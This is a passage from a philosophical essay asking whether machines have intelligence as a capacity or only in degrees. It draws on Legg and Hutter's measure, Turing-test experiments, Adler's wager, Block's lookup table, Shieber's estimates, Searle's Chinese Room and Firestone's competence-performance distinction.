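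Suppose, to keep the sums small, that there are only two environments. In both, the agent says "up" or "down" in each round. The first round is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so all the rounds together are worth 1. One environment pays for "up" and the other for "down". Let their shortest descriptions be 3 and 4 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/16. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

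A random agent tosses a coin in every round, so it can expect half of the available reward in either environment. A learner starts with "up" and switches to "down" if the first round gives no reward. It gets all the reward in the first environment and all but the first round's 1/2 in the second.

| Agent | Reward where "up" pays (weight 1/8) | Reward where "down" pays (weight 1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
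| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/32 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/2 | 5/32 |

The learner is more intelligent than the random agent, but the random agent still scores above zero because it collects some reward by luck, even though it ignores what happens to it. Legg and Hutter put such an agent at the bottom of their scale, at least among agents that are not trying to do badly. The scale has no point at which intelligence begins, so saying that the learner "has intelligence" can only mean that its score is high enough for the speaker's purpose.

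The measure can also provide an answer to Kenny's point about newborns. Legg and Hutter discuss an old definition of intelligence by the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is nearly Kenny's phrase for the mind. They say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long the child is given to learn. Since V adds up rewards over the agent's whole future, an agent that starts badly and learns fast gets credit for what it will do later. The infant's power to learn a language counts as part of her long-run performance, so there is no need for a separate second-order capacity. This is probably the degree-first view's best reply to the case of the newborn, though it doesn't address the case of permanent brain damage.

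However, we cannot learn much about what an agent is like from a low score. A third agent, which always says "up", earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. It scores 4/32 and beats the random agent, although it responds to nothing. If we had written the descriptions in a different programming language, in which the environment that rewards "down" was the shorter by one bit, the two weights would swap. The agent that always says "up" would then drop to 2/32, behind the random agent's 3/32, although neither agent's behaviour had changed. Legg and Hutter note that a change of language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which they expect to be small, but here one bit each way is enough to reverse the order.

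The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raised the general form of this worry in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion hosted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He pointed out that a high score means doing well on average over problems drawn from one particular probability distribution. The result is universal only if that distribution is the objectively correct one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise accepts the link between intelligence and performance over many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is also a practical difficulty, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge. People can only approximate the score, because no program can compute K exactly.

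A capacity-first philosopher will notice that here again a yes-or-no condition comes before the degrees. Legg and Hutter say that their formula applies to any system that can receive and generate information with a view to achieving goals, so a stone gets no score at all. They also consider an agent that is intelligent but has no goals to pursue, and set it aside because its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". That is a good reason for an engineer to ignore such an agent, but it doesn't show that there couldn't be one.

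### The claim that machines already have it

To apply the degree-first view to a real machine, one has to judge its performance more roughly. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues do this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the *Nature* article that Feser was answering. They treat general intelligence as enough breadth, meaning competence in many domains, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. They grant that no "bright line" separates having it from lacking it and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. But they think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they multiply quickly.

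Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as described by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers by February 2026. Their evidence includes a conversation test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed.

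Their main argument is that fairness requires judging language models by the standard we apply to people. We infer other people's understanding from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and usually from much less than language models have already done. Chen and colleagues also complain of sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success", which fairly describes some of the predictions in this debate.

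Philosophers replied within days, and not all of them disagreed. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years. The most searching objection came from Tim Maudlin at Daily Nous. He argued that an imagined lookup table, a machine that only retrieves stored replies, could handle any task carried out through a keyboard if it were big enough, yet no one would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot be the ability to do what people can do. He added that treating humans and machines differently need not be bias. In a grocer's shop he can tell at a glance that something is fruit, but if he knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, he would want to look more closely. Whether an answer came from an unaided human brain or a computer is likewise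 relevant information.

These are two arguments, and the second is better. It says that a good performance is weaker evidence of intelligence when there is another likely explanation for it, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. It also allows that machines might eventually provide enough evidence. The lookup table refutes the claim that correct outputs alone *amount to* intelligence, if one agrees with Maudlin that the table is unintelligent. Some do not agree. Kei-Sing Ng, in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), is willing to call a system intelligent if its outputs are right, even if it relies heavily on memorising. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, and Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that large. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

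Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues use their definition of general intelligence. They define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human being can do, which makes human beings the standard. Yet when critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric. They might reply that "almost all" lets them leave out a few bodily tasks, but then they would have to say how many other tasks could be left out too.

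Two further objections in the same discussion concern the power to acquire abilities. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues admit that current models do not form independent goals, but compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it spoke only when asked. Elisa Freschi objected to their reply about learning. Children learn concepts from a few examples and language models need enormous numbers, but Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but whether it applies to intelligence depends on whether intelligence is the skill itself or the ability to learn skills. Legg and Hutter would side with Freschi, because their measure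 lowers an agent's score for every reward it misses while it is learning.

A commenter at Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether "it" is intelligent. The word could refer to a model, a company's product, or one conversation among millions, and the commenter suspected that marketing had drawn the lines between them. This question is awkward for anyone who thinks a language model might have an intellect, because a capacity must belong to something. It is less awkward for someone who only wants to score performance, since one can test a product without deciding what sort of individual it is.

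*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosopher's blog, objects to the question more than to the answer. It criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from general intelligence to "artificial general intelligence", a term that carries its own expectations. It concludes that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Strange intelligence

Chen and colleagues still assume that it makes sense to ask how far a machine has got. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) think most discussion of AI goes wrong by making this assumption. They reject the "linear model", on which AI advances along a single scale from narrow programs, past the human level, to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and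 a system can be superb with some and hopeless with others. Scoring a system with one number requires deciding how to divide up the tasks and how much each should count, and they see no way to do so that isn't arbitrary.

Suppose that system A solves 90% of a set of proofs and 20% of a set of visual puzzles, while system B solves 50% of each. If the two sets count equally, A averages 55% and B 50%, so A is ahead. If the puzzles count double, A averages about 43% and B is ahead. These figures are invented, but in most comparisons between people and machines, the ranking also depends on how much each task counts.

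"More intelligent" is then incomplete until someone says by which measure. The phrase is still useful without one when every sensible measure gives the same result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human being "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Easwaran says much the same about thermostats, but he doubts that one can say whether people or some of the newer artificial systems are "more general", since their ranges are too different. On this view, a higher score on a given test is still a fact about the machine, but it doesn't measure how much closer the machine has come to human intelligence.

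Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and the intelligence of AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. Strange intelligence mixes superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. In their example, tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can reliably mislead image-recognition programs. A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, though critics had taken the errors to show that the programs had no grasp of what they were classifying. People also fall for optical illusions, and this isn't taken to show that they lack general intelligence.

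This weakens Feser's remark that clever questions can trip programs up. An absurd mistake by a person would be alarming, because people who understand a subject seldom make such mistakes. We should expect a strange intelligence to make them whether or not it understands, so they are weaker evidence that it doesn't. Its successes at the same task must then also be weaker evidence that it does, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept. A high IQ score is evidence of a person's other abilities because the two go together in human beings, but in a machine it may show only that the machine is good at IQ tests.

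They also reject the idea of a single general intelligence, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several more specific abilities. They suggest that sight and verbal puzzles may have only a label in common. Other psychologists have disagreed, including Arthur Jensen, whom Legg and Hutter quote describing intelligence as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance". The evidence bears on a capacity that *explains how well* people do at different things, since a single capacity could hardly explain skills that vary independently. It bears much less on a capacity that people need in order to do those things at all. Running and singing both require lungs, though good runners often sing badly. An intellect could likewise be necessary for many skills but explain very little about how good anyone is at them.

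### Differences in kind that come from differences in degree

A person can accept that having an intellect is a real yes-or-no matter and still think that it arises by degrees. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defines the relevant terms in *Intellect* (republished in 2020). Two things differ in degree when one has more of a property they share, and in kind when one has a property the other lacks. A difference in kind is *superficial* if an underlying difference in degree causes it, and *radical* if it does not. The differences between ice, water and steam are superficial. They seem to be differences in kind, because we can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe in steam, but all three consist of the same molecules moving in different ways. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Judith Economos, 1968) reports that Adler's earlier book of 1967 described such cases in terms of a "critical threshold"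 on a continuum.

"Superficial" is a poor word for the difference between ice and liquid water, and the example is more useful than Adler made it. Liquids can be more or less runny, but ice is not just a very thick liquid, so being liquid comes before being more or less runny. Yet ice becomes liquid only because its molecules move faster. In the same way, having an intellect could come before having any degree of intelligence, and an intellect could still appear only when something else, such as the size of a brain or the amount of a machine's training, passes a certain point.

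If so, the capacity-first view allows that larger models might be closer to having an intellect while still having none. Similarly, heating a block of ice from −20°C to −5°C brings it closer to melting without making it any more liquid. But we know what temperature is and at what temperature ice melts. Nobody knows which quantity corresponds to temperature for an intellect, and it may not be the one that test scores track.

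There may also be no such point. Glass softens gradually as it heats, and there is no temperature at which it turns from solid to liquid. If intelligence is like glass, the only threshold is the kind Coelho Mollo proposed, which researchers place wherever they find it useful.

Adler thought the difference between human beings and other animals was radical. He argued that our concepts are universal, since the concept of a triangle covers all triangles, whereas everything material is particular. He inferred that a brain alone could not produce a concept. Economos answered that a person can think about something universal by means of a particular state of a material brain, just as a particular mark of ink can be an instance of a word. She also questioned the term "radical". Everything has some property that nothing else has, if only its exact position, so everything differs radically from everything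 else unless we restrict which properties count. Some apparent gaps come from our vocabulary. For example, a single molecule has no temperature, but only because physicists define temperature for large numbers of molecules.

Unlike Feser, Adler said what would change his mind. He wrote that if a purely material machine could do everything the human mind can do, we would have to conclude that matter is sufficient for thought, and he named conversation as the test. He would have concluded that enough of the right machinery can produce an intellect, but not that people lack one or that the word means only a high score.

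### What researchers say when someone asks them

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 whether they agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. They received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, in fields that included language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics. Only 29% agreed, and 3% agreed strongly. About 40% agreed when asked about future systems using similar technology. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems are intelligent, the most of any group, while about 56% of students agreed. Researchers who aimed to build intelligent technology were more likely than others to think it already existed.

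There was much more agreement about what intelligence involves. When respondents were asked which criteria mattered to their own use of the word, 86% chose generalisation, meaning success with new types of data and situations, 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. For each of these, more than half thought that current systems lacked it. But 62% believed that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and many people gave up on the survey soon after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers struggle to say what they mean by the word.

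The respondents also marked which living things and machines on a list they considered intelligent. Language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Ants cannot pass exams, so these researchers were evidently not using "intelligent" in Chen and colleagues' sense of success at human intellectual work. They may have meant a capacity that ants have and programs lack, or they may equally have been judging performance and valuing the ability to find food in a changing world above the ability to write essays. Someone who disagrees that a model is intelligent might mean that it has no intellect, or only that it isn't good enough yet, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which. Several respondents objected that intelligence is a spectrum.

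A survey of this kind can establish how a group of people used a word at a certain time. The respondents were volunteers, largely Western, and the systems they were asked about are now two years old, so the 29% describes past usage. Usage has some bearing on the definitional claim that degrees of intelligence make sense only where there is an intellect, since a definition that most competent speakers would reject needs a good justification. But it has no bearing on whether a given machine has an intellect, just as a poll of sailors could not have settled whether whales are fish. Patrick Gamez, another of the commenters at Daily Nous, reads Turing as predicting that people would start calling machines intelligent once machines could deal with us on human terms. If the same survey found 90% agreement next year, the cause might be a change in the machines or in what people mean by the word.

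## What conversation can show

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called it absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll on how people use the words. He proposed instead to test how well a machine can hold a conversation. The philosopher René Descartes had put forward the same idea three centuries earlier, but to show that no machine could manage it.

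### Descartes and Turing

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would expose them. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when touched in the right place, but it could never arrange words to reply fittingly to whatever anyone said, as even the dullest people can. Second, it might do many things as well as we do or better, but it would certainly fail at others. He argued that reason is "an universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough parts for every situation in life, meaning that the chance is too small to take seriously, not that the idea contradicts itself.

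Descartes designed the test of speech to detect whether something has reason, regardless of how much. He argued that talking takes very little reason, so an animal that cannot talk has none, rather than less than we have. He also treated exceptional skill as evidence against reason. If reason explained why some animals outdo us at certain tasks, they would have more of it than we do and would outdo us at everything. Since they do badly at other tasks, something else must explain their skill, just as wheels and weights explain why a clock keeps better time than we can. This argument assumes that a single power underlies every skill, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. Without that assumption, uneven skills are much weaker evidence that an animal or a machine has no reason.

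The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions archival evidence that Turing probably knew of Descartes's test. His own version is a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most researchers now use, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

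Turing expected passing the imitation game to show more about a machine than failing it. A machine might think in a way very unlike ours and fail for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a computer would fail because his arithmetic is slow. Turing granted that this was a strong objection to the game, but said it need not trouble us if a machine does play well.

### Adler's wager

Adler thought the human intellect was immaterial, but he was willing to accept a machine's conversation as proof that he was wrong, and he specified the conditions.

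In *The Challenge to the Computer* (2004), a reprinted chapter of his 1967 book, Adler set aside whether machines think, because the answer will be yes in some senses of "think" and probably no in others. He asked only whether they have the power of conceptual thought, and he took using sentences in open conversation as the sign of it. We credit people with conceptual thought and deny it to other animals because people talk in sentences and animals don't. So he wrote that we would be "equally justified" in crediting it to a machine that conversed in English. A machine that couldn't would lack conceptual thought, however clever it was in other ways.

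Adler's one condition was that the machine could not be a computer whose makers had decided in advance what it would do with each input. This makes sense, because the replies of such a computer might show only that its programmers could think. The makers of Adler's "robot", as he called it, could build in some fixed connections, like those a human baby has at birth. He called this "infant programming", a phrase he borrowed from Turing. The robot would have to learn everything else, including English, from experience and teaching. It would also have to be capable of mistakes that no mechanical fault could fully explain. But Adler did not require it to work like a brain, just as an aeroplane does not have to work like a bird.

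Adler thought that if such a robot conversed as people do, its success would show that matter is enough for conceptual thought, in people as well as in machines. His own argument to the contrary "would be falsified by observable facts", and he would have to find the mistake in it. He thought it fanciful to say that the robot, too, had something immaterial in it, since its makers would have built it step by step from material parts, and nobody could seriously claim that something immaterial had entered unnoticed. Talking dolphins, he thought, would leave the matter open, because a dolphin might have an immaterial intellect just as a person might.

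In an August 1967 lecture, later published as *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), Adler said that free will, and with it the moral difference between persons and things, depended on the machines failing. He expected an answer within 50 to 150 years. One success would settle the question, while repeated failures would only make it increasingly probable that matter cannot think.

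By 1982 he had an argument that they would fail. In another lecture, published as *Angelism and Politics* (2019), Adler distinguished fixed responses that an animal has at birth, such as reflexes or an insect's instincts, from inborn abilities that are open until learning makes them definite, such as a baby's ability to learn any language. He now used "infant programming" to mean fixed responses alone, and said that machines had nothing else. He argued that a machine's makers might prepare it for any number of questions, but an interrogator would expose it by asking one more. This is close to Descartes's argument, with stored answers in place of mechanical parts. Adler allowed that machines might someday get open abilities too, but he thought this highly unlikely.

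At the end of the lecture, Adler added that a computer's thought is only a "counterfeit", because the computer does not know that it is thinking. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same lecture that a machine's success in conversation would support the materialists. If a machine that conversed perfectly could still be a counterfeit thinker, its success would not be decisive, and Adler's position would become much like Feser's.

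### What happened when people played the game

Jones and Bergen (2026) report three experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They had released the first two in 2025. The players in those two were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, half of them as interrogator. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and up to five minutes to decide which was the human. The median game was eight messages long.

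The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Some of the models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In the third experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 15-minute games. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 instead.

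Each figure below is the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
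| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators judged it human more often than they did the people it competed against. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they were not just guessing. Giving them three times as long did not help them identify LLaMa.

As a measure of intelligence, though, these scores are odd. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and explain physics and ELIZA can do neither. The introverted persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving the model intelligence or more of it. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Several people chose ELIZA because it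 seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen reply to the charge of trickery that a machine cannot win by tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They are partly right, because slang is not enough if a model can't follow the conversation and say something relevant. But an interrogator who asks about a weekend learns little about what else the person or machine can do.

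Turing's prediction also sets a low bar. The machine has to fool the interrogator in only 30% of games for him to be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 managed that without a persona, and ELIZA came close, with 27% among the Prolific players in the five-minute games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the prediction from the test itself, which can require a longer conversation and a higher percentage.

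A Finnish experiment had much longer games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have seen less of the language and because everyday Finnish differs so much from written Finnish. In May 2026 they ran 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes each. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16, and too unsure to count in three. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere between about 32% and 63%, so this is weaker evidence than the American results. The judges also had an outdated idea of what machines cannot do. In 23 exchanges they gave colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking that a reply came from a human, and they were right in only two.

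Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier study, with only human players, in which second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Nobody doubts that those players can think, so failing to pass as a particular kind of person is almost no evidence that someone can't. Turing was right to give failure little weight.

Turing's game comes closer to testing understanding when it is played without the human competitor. Rapaport (2026) recalls in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared this version to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and says that an expert who probes aggressively can still tell a language model from a person. But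 the expert can do this without showing that the model doesn't understand, just as an examiner can tell from a student's accent where she grew up without learning whether she understands the subject.

### Whether language models meet Adler's terms

Language models satisfy the main part of Adler's condition. Jones and Bergen describe them as networks that learn to produce language from statistical patterns and from feedback. Nobody writes their replies in advance, and they routinely answer questions nobody foresaw. The prediction about question N + 1 was therefore wrong. Adler had pictured a machine with only fixed responses, but language models are closer to the alternative he thought unlikely, a machine with open abilities that training makes definite.

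The models did much worse without the persona, but that doesn't show that the persona amounts to programming. An actor also gets a description of the part, and nobody says that whoever wrote the description is doing the acting. In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT also wrote the persona description. Segersven and Henttonen told it about the test, asked for instructions that would make a language model convincing, and added only a rule about length.

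A more serious doubt concerns how the models learn. Adler wanted a robot that learned from its own experience, as a child does. A language model learns mostly from what people have written, and its connections normally stay fixed after training, although it can use what someone tells it later in the same conversation. Anyone who insists on the comparison with a child can say that no machine has yet met Adler's terms. But he put most stress on the difference between a programmed machine and one that learns, and language models do learn. He would at least have had to reconsider his argument, some 58 years after he made the wager.

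It is unclear whether Adler should have accepted the wager. He argued as if free conversation required conceptual thought. A child learns to talk after hearing only a modest amount of speech, so it is hard to see how she could do it by imitation alone. A language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, nearly all of it by people who were thinking when they wrote it. Because the model has so much more to imitate, it is more probable than Adler supposed that a machine could converse well without an intellect. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the model's conversation is evidence of an intellect, but weaker evidence than the same conversation from a machine that had learned English as a child does.

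Someone who shares Adler's belief in an immaterial intellect could reject the test, as Feser in effect does. But speech was Adler's reason for crediting other people with conceptual thought and denying it to animals. Anyone who says that fluent speech is no sign of conceptual thought needs another reason for distinguishing people from animals in this way.

### Block's machine

Fluent conversation might also come from memory alone. The lookup table that Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues goes back to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is still the most careful version of the argument. Block explains that by "intelligent" he means possessing thought or reason, not being more intelligent than someone else, so his argument concerns the capacity. He attacks the idea that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.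 Before attacking this definition, he makes it as strong as he can. He says "capacity" instead of "disposition" so that it covers people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid, and he makes sure it doesn't depend on what a gullible judge happens to believe.

His machine works like this:

1. Consider every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
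2. A team of programmers picks out every series that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To give that party a definite personality, they might write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
3. They store all these conversations in the machine.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
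5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Whatever the interrogator types, the machine has a sensible reply. So it is intelligent by the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation although one can think and the other cannot, because they produce their replies differently. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

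Block denies that the same complaint applies to every machine. When his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of that pun in that same conversation. If engineers instead built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents produced her. Halpern's remark that machine intelligence is really in the past fits the table, but that doesn't show it fits a machine that learns. Block also doesn't require a thinker to work as we do. Martians with a quite different psychology could be intelligent, provided that they didn't simply look up their replies.

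A degree-first philosopher who agrees that the table is unintelligent has to add a condition about how the performance is produced. This concession doesn't commit the philosopher to a separate intellect. Block says only that the table lacks a certain "richness" of information processing. He admits that he cannot say exactly what this richness is, but suggests that it may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. Richness of that kind could well come in degrees.

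### How big the table would have to be

Nobody could build Block's machine. He estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary counterexample refutes it.

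That is a good defense of a claim about definitions, but people who talk to actual machines want to know what the conversation is evidence for, and a machine that cannot exist is not a rival explanation for it. Shieber (2006) builds on this point in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* He accepts that Block is right in principle, and asks for a proof with a tiny, calculable chance of error instead of a strictly logical one.

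He first asks how one can get from a limited number of tests to a general ability. Let *g* be the share of all possible conversations that a system must be able to handle before we say that it has the ability, and let *s* be the larger share that it must handle in the tests. If an interrogator draws *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, then

probability that a system without the ability passes < e^(−ck), where c = (s − g)² / (2(1 − g)).

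Shieber takes *g* to be 1/2 and *s* to be 3/4, which makes c = (1/4)² / 1 = 1/16. With 1,000 tests the chance of a mistaken pass is below e^(−62.5), or about 1 in 10^27. With 300 tests it is below e^(−18.75), about 1 in 140 million. (Shieber prints a figure of 1 in 10 billion for 300 tests, but his formula does not give it. The argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

He then asks how much a system would have to store in order to have this ability by memory alone. English carries only about one bit of information per character, since people can often guess the next letter from the ones before. There are therefore about 2^n different things that an interrogator might say in *n* characters, and a table needs an entry for each. From work in physics Shieber takes the most that the whole universe could store to be about 10^120 bits, and to be safe he rounds this up to 10^200. The table outgrows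 the universe when

2^n > 10^200, that is, when n > 200 × log₂10 ≈ 664.

Shieber puts the limit at 670 characters, or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at 200 words a minute. If the table has to cover only half of the possibilities, the limit rises by a single character. Without the rounding up, *n* is about 400, and the table becomes too big for the universe after about 24 seconds of talk.

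The same calculation can be done for a real machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up roughly 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, and 2^n passes that figure when *n* is about 43. A complete table of that size could only cover conversations of up to eight or nine words, so the model isn't keeping up a fifteen-minute conversation by looking it up in a complete list.

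This quantifies what Descartes called morally impossible. He reasoned that no machine could converse because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each reply. Machines now do converse, so by the same reasoning they must have some more general method.

However, the calculation assumes that the interrogator draws conversations at random from everything that anyone could say, and real interrogators don't. Jones and Bergen ran 254 five-minute games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, not far short of Shieber's 300, but the interrogators mostly asked what people ask strangers. Block had anticipated that a machine that only had to do as well as an ordinary, inattentive person might get by with a fairly small stock of conversations and some tricks like those of ELIZA, which answers any mention of a father with a question about fathers. To rule out such a machine, the interrogator has to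 ask questions that nobody would have prepared for. People ask current models such questions all the time and get sensible answers, but passing a test made up of small talk is not good evidence of general ability in Shieber's sense.

Even a perfect result could show only that a system produces sensible replies by some compact method. Shieber needs the further premise that anything which does this is intelligent. He says that the premise only makes precise the demand that the system should not have memorised its replies. Block had already rejected a similar condition. He imagines a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it needn't grow as the conversation gets longer. Yet in Block's opinion it is only working out where particles go, and isn't doing philosophy when you would be. Many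 people will be less sure about this case than about the table, because the computer in effect contains a working model of someone who *is* thinking. But the case does show that ruling out memorisation is not enough to establish thought.

### A rule book instead of a table

John Searle's Chinese Room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns the same gap. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a book of rules in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Shieber's calculation doesn't affect this argument, because the rules need not list whole conversations and can be as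 compact as any program that works.

The best-known answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle responded that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that he would be carrying out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, much as he is unaware of most of what his own brain does.

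That belief is strange, but Searle hasn't shown it is false. He concludes that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, and that step needs its own argument. More conversation won't provide one, because Searle and his critics expect the same answers from the room.

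## What controlled experiments can show

When a system answers well in conversation, it is hard to tell whether it has understood the question or reached the answer some other way. An experimenter can investigate by changing one feature of a task, keeping the idea behind it the same, and seeing whether the performance changes. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, Hans usually failed. He had been relying on the questioner's posture, which changed slightly when his taps reached the right number.

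Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, proposes that researchers work out which mental capacities human communication requires, find experiments that can detect them, and adapt those experiments to test AI systems. They can do this without understanding how a neural network works, just as we don't need to understand the brain to know that people can communicate.

### Competence and performance

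In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the speaker's actual use of it. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance but not competence. For example, "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Most people get lost when they hear the sentence but can work it out with pencil and paper, so they know the grammar and lack only the memory to apply it in their heads.

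Competence in this sense is narrower than an intellect because it is knowledge of something in particular, such as English or addition. So it is closer to what Aristotle's trained grammarian has than to what his untaught learner has. But anyone who thinks an intellect is a power to grasp concepts should count competence with many concepts as evidence of an intellect.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A system may have a competence and still fail because of an unrelated limit, or lack the competence and succeed by a shortcut, as Hans did. Firestone therefore recommends putting people and machines under the same limits before comparing them. For instance, an image-recognition program may label a patch of meaningless texture as a familiar object, but it has to choose from a fixed list of labels,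 while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a choice of labels and asked which one a machine would pick, the participants chose the machine's label more often than chance.

A side constraint makes a system that has the competence more likely to fail, and a shortcut makes a system that lacks it more likely to succeed. Both bring the likelihood ratio closer to one, so a good experiment removes them.

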